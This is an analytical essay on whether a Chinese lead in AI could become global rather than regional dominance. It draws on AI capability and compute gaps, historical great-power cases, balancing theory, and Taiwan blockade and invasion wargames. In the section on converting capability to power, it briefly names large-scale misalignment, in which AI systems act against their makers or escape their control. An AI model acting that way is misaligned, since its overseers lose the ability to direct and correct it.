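# How a Chinese Lead in Advanced AI Could Become Global Rather Than Regional Dominance

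## What a Chinese AI lead and global dominance would mean

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of national power. Much of the debate about their rivalry concerns which country will build the most capable systems first and what it could then do to the other. China, now a strong power in East Asia, could take the lead and become the dominant power worldwide. To do so, it would have to overtake the United States in AI, turn better AI into military, economic or political strength, and use that strength against distant states, several of which have nuclear weapons.

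A Chinese lead at the frontier of AI is hypothetical. As of late 2026, American companies had the most capable models and most of the computing power.

### Leverage, regional dominance and global dominance

Leverage is the ability to win particular concessions by threatening harm. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, Beijing froze political relations with Norway, and Norwegian salmon exporters lost much of their share of the Chinese market. In December 2016 the Norwegian government signed a statement promising not to support actions that undermine China's core interests, and relations resumed. Norway stayed in NATO and ran the rest of its foreign policy much as before.

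Regional dominance is the power to prevail over any other state within one part of the world, here the Western Pacific. China would have it if its forces could close the seas around Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines and the US Navy could not reopen them. Japan and the Philippines would then have to settle their maritime disputes on China's terms. The United States would have suffered a serious defeat, but no other state could dictate its laws or its defences at home.

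Global dominance means the power to impose terms on every other state, including other great powers, on matters vital to them. With that power, China could, for example, make the United States scrap its nuclear-missile submarines. No state has ever had such power. Even the United States, which had no military equal in the years after 1991, could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

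In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological or other lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". A state could have this advantage without becoming globally dominant, because it might choose not to use it or misjudge what it had.

Whether Beijing wants global dominance is a separate, disputed question. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would never seek hegemony or expansion, and Chinese leaders have made similar statements since the 1970s. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi argues from party documents that China has a strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan conclude from the official record that China's aims are limited.

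### Three kinds of AI lead

A country described as "ahead in AI" may have more capable top models, more compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs models), or more people and organisations using its systems. China's position differs a good deal across these three measures.

The longest-running data on the capability gap comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026, still puts the gap at six to seven months. It would add about two more, because Epoch AI dates models by public release and American labs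 often keep their best models in-house for months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It expected the lag to reach as much as nine months.

Other measurements look better for China. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. However, the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain, so the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 may still represent months of work. Only three of the top 15 models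 on LiveBench were Chinese.

Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run and modify them, have lagged the frontier by just four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though the category is not the same as "Chinese models". The average gap in that comparison was eight index points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI calculates separately. A lag of six to nine months is a fair reading of this evidence, with real uncertainty about what American labs have not released.

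China is much further behind in compute. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. The gap between national totals is smaller. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China 15 per cent. China's abundant electricity does not close the gap. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that cheap power helps to run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

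The institute calculates that, on past trends, a sixteenfold advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, although several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to it. If the estimate is roughly right, it is a problem for any forecast of a Chinese lead, because distillation can bring a lab to within a few months of the strongest models but can't take it past them. China would need some other source of progress to pass the American labs and stay ahead, such as a large domestic supply of chips or a better training method.

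China comes nearest to a lead in breadth of use, which is also the hardest of the three to measure. Most Chinese companies publish their best models for free, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes these as popular everywhere, including in the United States. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, sees a Chinese advantage in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, where low prices matter more. But so far, cheap and freely available models have not brought China the most users or revenue. The chatbot of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

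### From capability to power

Even if China took the lead and was first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, it would still have to convert the technology into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically give China or the United States geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and the AI would have to do those tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives. Stokes warns that this conversion may prove unworkable in some cases.

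The power China gains from a more capable model would also depend on what the model costs to run. If a model could do the work of a skilled weapons engineer but cost more per hour than the engineer, the Chinese military would gain little from it. If the model were cheap, the number of copies China could run at once would depend on its stock of chips. A rival with 16 times the compute could run far more copies of a slightly weaker model on the same problem. A lead in capability without compute might therefore give China much less power than one would expect from the model's test scores.

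Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions or escape their direction
- downstream political effects.

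The list covers losses of power as well as gains. Reaching advanced AI first could leave a government weaker if its AI systems escaped its control or if its society broke down under the economic shock.

How long conversion takes is disputed. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, draws on interviews with senior American national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. One of them, former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, said AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well those forces assimilate it. The paper compares this to early electrification, when factory owners simply replaced central mechanical power with electricity and missed much of what it could do.

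Anthropic expects a faster process. Its *2028* (2026) argues that a regime with a new capability in targeting, drone swarms or the discovery of software flaws could field it within weeks, and that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China and competes with Chinese labs, so it has an interest in raising alarm. The two views may apply to different tasks. An AI system that finds a flaw in a foreign network is useful the same day, but a better submarine designed by AI is of no use until a shipyard has built it and a crew has learned to operate it.

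### Would the first to superintelligence win outright?

Some writers think the leading country could easily convert an AI lead into global dominance, because its advantage would grow too fast for anyone to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, both consider how a small initial lead could become decisive. In this argument, the first country with AI that can do AI research improves its models faster, and the improved models speed up research again, eventually producing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. The leader could then use it to disable a rival's military command by cyberattack, or to gain a scientific lead that nobody could close.

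A lead of a few months might matter a great deal. If research in the leading country ran ten times faster than before, and the rival's did not, seven months would be enough for nearly six years of progress at the old pace. RAND, an American research organisation, uses a related term, "decisive economic advantage", for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing.

Drexel, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, replies that all this holds only if someone can make a breakthrough that others cannot soon repeat, which may not be possible. He notes that many researchers who expect rapid progress have grown sceptical of a sudden takeoff, and that the follower has stayed within months of the leader. He cites the atomic bomb, which many of its builders expected to give America a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly ended after four years. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development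 of AI really a "race"?* quotes a letter in which the technology analyst Dan Wang makes the same comparison and concludes that a monopoly on superintelligence would be doubtful unless the advantage were immediately decisive.

Wang's "unless" is the crucial condition. A lead is decisive if its holder can turn it into irresistible power before the rival catches up, and nobody can yet measure how long either would take. The history of the atomic bomb is imperfect evidence about both. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang's letter for the Lowy Institute, says the Second World War would surely have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the bomb first, while coming second made less difference in the Cold War. The American monopoly lasted four years, but that doesn't establish what a more ruthless government might have done with it.

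Drexel and Wang write mainly about an American lead. A Chinese lead looks even harder to defend, because the American labs trying to catch up would have many times the compute. To keep their lead, Chinese labs would also have to stop publishing their best models, which Anthropic reports they are already beginning to do.

### Asymmetric dependence

A state can also gain power over others without a sudden breakthrough, if they come to need something it controls. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which describes two ways trade strengthens a state. The supply effect is that imports give the state goods it needs, including for war. The influence effect comes from its partners' reliance on the trade, which lets the state threaten to stop trading with them.

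That threat works when ending trade would hurt the partner much more than the state making the threat, and the partner cannot easily buy or sell elsewhere. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. Both Germany and Bulgaria gained from trading with each other, but by 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade and Bulgaria for a tiny share of Germany's, so ending it would have ruined only Bulgaria.

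In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks. Global networks for payments or data tend to concentrate on a few central nodes. A state with legal authority over a node, and the institutions to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send each other payment messages, illustrates both. The US Treasury used SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

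AI could create new nodes of this kind. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) warns that European states may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI systems and economic and strategic marginalisation. The risks of dependence vary greatly with how a country obtains its AI. A ministry that sends its requests to a model in a Chinese data centre exposes its data and can lose the service overnight. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, Beijing cannot switch the model off, though the ministry may still want the next version. So the free models that account for much of China's reach abroad give it rather little power to cut other countries off.

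China and its foreign customers also depend on each other. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China has a protected home market and vast production capacity, but beyond the models themselves it can create value in AI only if it can sell to the rest of the world. Rhodium sees this as an opening for a coalition of other states to set their own network standards and reserve part of the market for non-Chinese suppliers.

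## How earlier powers moved from regional to global reach

Over the past two centuries, Britain and then the United States built military and economic power that reached every inhabited continent, but neither ever had global dominance. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and the Soviet Union each became a leading regional power and tried to go further, but they also fell short of global dominance and lost most of what they had gained.

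### Britain after 1815

Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars with the strongest navy in the world, the first industrial economy and no land border at home to defend, so it could keep a small army and spend heavily on ships. The Vienna peace settlement also helped by leaving several great powers on the European mainland, each occupied with watching the others. Britain kept colonies such as Malta, Ceylon and the Cape. The Mariners' Museum's *The Congress of Vienna and British Offshore Balancing Strategy* (2024) describes such possessions as sources of raw materials, markets for British goods and bases from which the navy protected shipping.

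In the First Opium War (1839–42), Britain turned a technological lead into power over a distant empire. Its steamships could tow warships up the Yangtze against the current, and in July 1842 its troops took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal carried grain north to Beijing. The Qing government could not do without that supply. Within weeks, and without Britain having to conquer China, it agreed to cede Hong Kong, open five ports and pay an indemnity.

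No coalition of great powers formed against Britain in the century after Waterloo, although Indians, Afghans and Boers fought British rule or invasion and Russia competed with Britain across Asia. But British power was weak on the European mainland. In 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, hinted in Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight others too. Prussia and Austria attacked the next year and took two duchies from the Danish crown. Britain, which had a small army and no ally willing to join it, stayed out.

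### The United States from 1898 to 1945

By 1898 the United States had the world's largest industrial economy and no strong neighbour. That year it took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain and annexed Hawaii. Filipinos fought American occupation for years. Britain had the only navy that could have obstructed American expansion, but it was more worried about Germany. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to a share in any canal across Central America.

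The United States still had little military reach beyond its own hemisphere and a few Pacific islands. The National Interest's *Dilemmas of the Modern Navy* recounts that the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan saw the fleet mainly as a force for the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico, where it would keep hostile ships, probably German, away from the approaches to the Panama Canal. Few people imagined an American navy on every ocean until Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act in July 1940, a month after France fell. In September, Britain granted the United States bases from Newfoundland to British Guiana and received 50 old destroyers.

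The United States was the leading industrial power for about half a century before it gained worldwide military reach through two world wars. In 1945 its factories were undamaged, while Germany and Japan were in ruins and Britain was deep in debt. West European governments then asked the United States to stay and protect them from the Soviet Union, an arrangement the historian Geir Lundestad called "empire by invitation".

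### Three powers that failed

Before 1914, Imperial Germany had the strongest army in Europe and produced more than twice as much steel as Britain. But its ships had to cross the North Sea and pass Britain to reach the oceans. After Germany began building a battle fleet in 1898, Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia, which had already allied against Germany. In the First World War, the British blockade kept the German surface fleet close to home, and Germany's attempt to break out with submarines brought the United States into the war.

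A commentary from China-US Focus compares China's position today with Germany's in both world wars, and argues that even a navy five times as large could not safely leave Chinese coastal waters in a war. The German record doesn't support a claim this absolute, because geography confined Germany only while other states held the coasts around it. In 1940 Germany conquered Norway and France, which gave its submarines ports on the open Atlantic.

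Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, annexed Korea in 1910 and seized Manchuria in 1931. However, it bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in 1941, and Japan then had to choose between retreat and war. Germany's victories in Europe had left the Dutch and British colonies of South-East Asia poorly defended, and Japan overran them within months. But much of its army was still fighting in China, American submarines sank the ships that brought oil home, and Japan never had enough industry to replace its losses.

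The Soviet Union ended the Second World War with the largest army in Europe and control of the continent's eastern half. It later gained partners much further away through decolonisation, including Cuba, Vietnam, Angola and Ethiopia. But its economy was never much more than half the size of America's, and it faced opponents to both west and east. Western Europe and Japan allied with the United States, and after 1960 China turned from an ally into an enemy. The Soviet Union had global reach for about 20 years but could not afford to keep it.

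### Why water stops armies

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a great power can dominate its own region but not the globe, because of what he calls "the stopping power of water". A navy can carry troops to a distant coast, but if a great power defends that coast, the troops must land in limited numbers and rely on supplies from the ships, while the defenders reinforce by road and rail. He makes an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority over all others, but thinks such superiority is unlikely.

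Mearsheimer also argues that a state that dominates its region no longer has to guard against its neighbours and is free to intervene elsewhere. In *We Asked John Mearsheimer*, he says this reasoning led the United States to help stop Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and should now lead it to stop China from dominating Asia. *The Case for Offshore Balancing* (2016), which he wrote with Stephen Walt, warns that a regional hegemon might ally with countries in the Western Hemisphere and interfere near the United States.

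There is little evidence that regional dominance leads to global reach, because by Mearsheimer's own account the United States is the only regional hegemon of modern times. Britain conquered India without dominating Europe, since it needed only that no other power dominate Europe. The Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962 even though it had hostile alliances on its borders. Regional dominance would surely free Chinese ships and money for use elsewhere, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for power in distant regions.

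America's overseas bases are a harder test for the argument that water limits an army's reach. The anthropologist David Vine counted about 750 of them in some 80 countries and territories in 2021. An army that already has a base across the water doesn't have to fight its way ashore. Even the forces that landed in Normandy in 1944 set out from friendly ports about 160 kilometres away, while most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union.

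*Revisiting Insularity and Expansion* (2022) argues that Mearsheimer and others focus too narrowly on conquest and so understate how far great powers can expand through spheres of influence, areas where one power dominates the strategic affairs of other states. A state surrounded by sea spends less on its own security, so it has more left for projecting power abroad. It also seems less threatening to other states than a neighbor would.

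But bases that depend on the host's consent give limited control. Charles de Gaulle ordered American forces out of France in 1966, the Philippine Senate rejected a new bases treaty in 1991, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003. All three countries were American allies. So Mearsheimer underrates how far a state can project power overseas when other countries willingly host its forces, but he is right that this has never given a state control of other great powers.

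### When other states combine against the leader

Resistance from other states defeated Germany and Japan and helped exhaust the Soviet Union. The political scientist Christopher Layne writes of a "seemingly ironclad rule" that hegemons always provoke a coalition that defeats them. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) argues that this rule holds on continents such as Europe but not at sea.

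They examined five centuries of alliances among the great powers, treating Europe and the global maritime system separately. In each, they compared how concentrated power was in the leading state with how often other great powers formed coalitions against it and how large those coalitions were. Coalitions against the leader were frequent in Europe and much rarer at sea. The more naval power the leader had, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

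*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), an earlier paper by the same authors, adds that great powers combined against a leading land power only when it came close to dominating Europe.

The 2010 article, subtitled *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?*, attributes the difference to the kind of threat each power poses. A large army can cross a border, seize territory and replace a government. A sea power usually has a smaller army and wants trade more than land, so other great powers may resent its terms but don't fear for their survival. They may even want its protection against a stronger neighbour.

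Another possible explanation is that some states accepted British supremacy because they couldn't afford to challenge it. *Sea Power*, a study of more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, attributes the concentration of naval power to the high fixed cost of fleets. Heritage Foundation's *Thinking About a Day Without Sea Power* likewise allows that states may have both trusted the peace American power provided and thought it futile to confront that power directly.

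Coalitions against sea powers did sometimes form and win. France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain during the American War of Independence, and Britain lost 13 colonies. The finding also covers only great powers, and leading sea powers did invade other peoples, including Indians and Filipinos.

### Which kind of power China would be

China has features of both land and sea powers. RANE's *China's Amphibian Dilemma* notes that it has land borders with more countries than any other state and has the most warships. The American Interest's *China Sets Sail* (2010) says that, with one exception, China's rulers traditionally put land power first, but it describes a rapid turn to the sea in shipbuilding, merchant shipping, fishing and the navy. The Diplomat's *US Strategists on the Advantages and Limits of Sea Power* (2022) discusses the work of the strategist Jakub Grygiel, who considers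 the Chinese challenge both maritime and continental.

S. C. M. Paine, a historian at the US Naval War College, treats China as a continental power in a maritime world order. Her *By Land or by Sea* (2025) points out that 90 per cent of traded goods, by weight, travel by sea. She thinks no single state can keep the seas open, but a coalition of coastal states can make them safe. China depends on that trade more than Imperial Germany or the Soviet Union did, so a war at sea could badly harm it even without an invasion.

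By Levy and Thompson's reasoning, China would get little of the tolerance Britain enjoyed. It has territorial disputes with India on land and with Japan and the Philippines at sea, and it claims all of Taiwan. Levy and Thompson also expect sea powers to threaten one another more than they threaten land powers, which gives Japan and the United States another reason to keep working together to resist a growing Chinese navy.

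However, the same reasoning suggests that states' reactions would depend on how China used an AI lead. If China sold cheap AI services to distant countries, many of them might see it as a supplier rather than an enemy. Using AI to help invade Taiwan would look much more like the continental expansion that has provoked coalitions in the past, and might turn some of those customers away.

### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

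Military reach depends on an economy that can pay for it, and scholars disagree about how new technology raises one country above another. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner for the conventional view, that a great power became a hegemon through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Jeffrey Ding rejects this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most widely through its economy comes out ahead, regardless of where the technology was invented. Meacci (2025), in a review also titled *Technology and the rise of great powers*, notes that Ding's cases span three industrial revolutions.

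In the First Industrial Revolution, Ding credits Britain's rise more to the mechanics and machine-makers who brought iron machinery into many trades than to its lead in cotton. In the second, German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and had the best research chemists, but the United States overtook Britain because American factories spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next. In the third, Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and, for a time, memory chips. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but computing spread more widely in the United States, whose universities trained far more software engineers.

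Ding thinks a country needs many ordinary engineers more than it needs a few brilliant laboratories. If so, China's gap in using AI, which is smaller than its gap at the frontier, would matter more. But Ding argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

Ding's three cases are too few to rule out other causes. The United States had a far larger population and more natural resources than Germany, and Japan's growth stalled after a financial crash. Invention and adoption are also harder to separate when the inventor can withhold the technology, as the United States does with advanced chips. AI may not follow the old pattern if it can do engineering work itself, since a shortage of engineers would then slow its spread much less. Even if Ding is right, his theory explains only how a country becomes the leading economy, and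 the United States had the leading economy for decades before it had much influence over European or Asian security.

### Conditions for judging China

Taken together, the cases suggest five conditions for worldwide power:

- a home region secure enough that neighbours don't tie down most of the state's forces
- an economy that can pay for distant forces as well as home defence, which usually requires wide use of the newest technology
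- a route to the open ocean that enemies cannot close in wartime
- bases on the far side, in countries that want them or cannot refuse
- rivals who are divided, exhausted or more afraid of someone else.

A Chinese AI lead would most directly affect the second. It might help with the first and third if it made Chinese forces much stronger. The last two depend largely on what other governments decide, and better technology could make those governments more afraid of China.

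Five cases are a very small sample, and they are not independent. Germany's victories in 1940 opened the way for Japan, and the same American economy helped defeat both. Britain and the United States also benefited when their strongest rivals ruined one another in long wars, which no government can plan on.

The Soviet bid is also the only one of the five that began in the nuclear age. Earlier great powers could lose a war so badly that the victors occupied their capitals, as happened to France in 1814 and to Germany and Japan in 1945. In the Soviet Union's last decades, no country could have done this to it without risking nuclear destruction, and the Soviet Union could not do it to the United States.

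## Control of Taiwan and its chip factories

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, about 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast. Its factories make most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use. Beijing claims the island and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Control of Taiwan would improve China's military position, because the island lies in the middle of the first island chain, which runs from Japan through the Philippines towards the Malay Peninsula. It could also change how much compute each side has, either because China gained the factories or because the United States lost access to their chips.

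### What Taiwan makes

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Broadcom. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong says that every leading AI chip still passes through its factories. TSMC earned $46.7 billion from July to September 2026, 68 per cent of it from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The two newest chip generations, labelled 3 and 2 nanometres, brought in 41 per cent of its revenue from wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

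*The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, puts Taiwan's share of the world's leading-edge chips at more than 90 per cent. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but no other company could supply Nvidia and the other big designers at the volume Taiwan's TSMC does.

After a factory makes a wafer of AI chips, another plant has to cut out the processors and join each one to stacks of memory, close enough for data to move between them at high speed. This step, called advanced packaging, still happens mostly in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant has made a wafer of Nvidia AI chips, but the wafer then had to go to Taiwan for packaging, as Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore delay American-made chips as well.

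More production is moving abroad. According to Jacobs, TSMC has agreed to build four more plants in Arizona by 2028, beyond the three it had already promised. The company said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below, and it also plans packaging plants there. Projects by TSMC, Samsung and Intel should raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030, but the United States would still make only about 10 per cent of the world's chips. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is a poor guide to the American share of AI chips.

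### Political pressure

China would gain most if Taiwan's government accepted unification without a fight, because the factories, power stations and workforce would survive. Beijing would first have to convince the Taiwanese that resistance is hopeless or that American help will not come.

China put military pressure on Taiwan by sea and air in autumn 2026. In early November it massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the Western Pacific for an unannounced exercise, according to a senior Taiwanese security official cited in Khaleej Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The official said the exercise was larger than "Justice Mission 2025", China's last named drills around the island, and included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities. Ships came from three regional commands, which the official took as a sign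 that China was rehearsing both a blockade and wider operations across the Western Pacific. Taiwan counted 143 Chinese aircraft nearby in the first five days of November, compared with 223 in all of October, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán afirma que China realiza ejercicios de "negación de área"* (2026). All these figures come from Taiwanese officials, who have reason to publicise the threat. Beijing described the training of the aircraft carrier involved as routine.

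In a speech on 12 November, Xi Jinping urged peaceful "reunification" and did not mention force. A week later, at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, he told Donald Trump that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

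Trump also said that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) distinguishes this from "opposing" independence, the stronger wording Beijing wants. American presidents have used the weaker wording since the 1990s, so if the Chinese account is accurate, Trump conceded little.

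The Financial Times column quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. But the quoted passage does not cover a blockade, and Chinese leaders might revise their plans if they took the lead in AI.

Chinese pressure alone has done little to win Taiwanese support for unification. National Chengchi University's polls have found for years that only a tiny minority of Taiwanese want unification soon. A Chinese AI lead might make resistance look more hopeless, but it might equally prompt Taiwan to arm faster.

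### Quarantine and blockade

China could apply more pressure with a customs quarantine. Its coast guard would order ships bound for Taiwan to stop at a Chinese port for inspection, and Beijing would present this as domestic law enforcement. China's coast guard has more oceangoing vessels than any other, according to *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

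Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed out in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade, unlike a quarantine, is an act of war. He thought Beijing could justify a quarantine by alleging a breach of Chinese law, for instance on chip exports. At the same event, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, doubted that many countries would join a coalition against a blockade if their own ships only had to sail further out to sea.

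*LightsOut?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) tested Chinese quarantines and blockades of Taiwan in 26 wargames set in 2028. In 21 of them, the researchers fixed how far each side could escalate. At the lowest level, Chinese coast guards and militia boarded merchant ships without opening fire. At the highest, China attacked Taiwan and American forces, and the United States struck the Chinese mainland. In the other five games, the players decided how far to escalate. After each simulated week, for up to 20 weeks, a model calculated how many ships had reached Taiwan and the effect on its electricity supply and economy.

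Fuel was Taiwan's weak point in the war game described in Defense News' *A chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). Without resupply by ship, the island ran out of natural gas in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. In a baseline scenario with no deliveries, electricity fell to 20 per cent of its normal level by the ninth week. At that level all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, so China could shut down TSMC without attacking it.

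In war games, Taiwan's forces could defeat a quarantine by China's coast guard and militia. They struggled once China used submarines and mines, which sank 40 per cent of inbound ships even when the United States sent munitions. Cancian and colleagues conclude that the United States then had to join the fighting or accept Taiwan's surrender on China's terms.

With direct American help, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, but losses were heavy. In one game the United States and Taiwan lost more than 100 merchant ships, and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Two of the five free-play games became a general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. The researchers excluded nuclear weapons and assumed that Taiwan would resist, so the games cannot be used to estimate how often a real blockade would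 end in a quick surrender or a nuclear crisis.

### Invasion

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, 2023) describes 24 rounds of a war game in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, invades Taiwan in 2026. Three rounds used a base scenario with the assumptions Cancian and his co-authors thought most likely, including prompt American intervention and the use of bases in Japan. The PLA landed troops in all three but held only about 7 per cent of the island on average. American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles and submarines sank about 90 per cent of its landing ships, usually within ten days, and the PLA could not supply the soldiers it had landed.

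China lost an average of 138 major ships and 161 aircraft in these three games. In each game, the United States lost two aircraft carriers, 7 to 20 other large warships, and 168 to 372 aircraft. About nine in ten of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them.

Most of the other games gave China some advantage, such as late American entry, slow Taiwanese reactions or an important American missile that could not hit ships at sea. Average American losses rose to 484 aircraft, and many of these games ended in stalemate. But the PLA never took Taipei or more than a quarter of the island.

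China won in two special scenarios. In one, Taiwan fought alone, and Taipei fell after ten weeks and about 70,000 Chinese ground casualties. The researchers designed the other, "Ragnarok", to find out what China would need to defeat the United States. Japan stayed neutral and refused to let US forces use its bases, and China kept American bombers away. Chinese forces largely destroyed a two-carrier US fleet that tried to relieve the island, and the US Navy lost four carriers over the whole game.

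The researchers' confidence that Taiwan can hold therefore depends on political decisions in Washington and Tokyo. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, the legal condition for using its armed forces. Other analysts are less confident. Defense Priorities calls a successful defence of the island "conceivable", and classified American wargames have reportedly gone worse for the United States. Cancian suggests this is partly because many such games are designed to find weaknesses or cover only the first few days, when American forces are at their weakest.

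An AI lead could change some of the assumptions behind these results. Better software for finding ships could help Chinese missiles hit them further from the coast. A cyberattack on Taiwan's military command might delay the response of its ground forces, as in the games where they did not react for four days. That delay helped the PLA enlarge its beachhead but not take the island. AI could do less about the shortage of landing ships, which China would have to build before the war, and it could not determine whether Japan opens its bases.

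### Capturing the factories

Even a successful invasion might not give China working factories. The most advanced plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. American and Japanese companies supply many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that keeps for only months, and American companies dominate chip design software. The machines also need steady supplies of spare parts and frequent servicing by specialist engineers.

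In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force. He said an invasion would cut its links with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States, and its factories would stop working. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the factories' lithography machines remotely.

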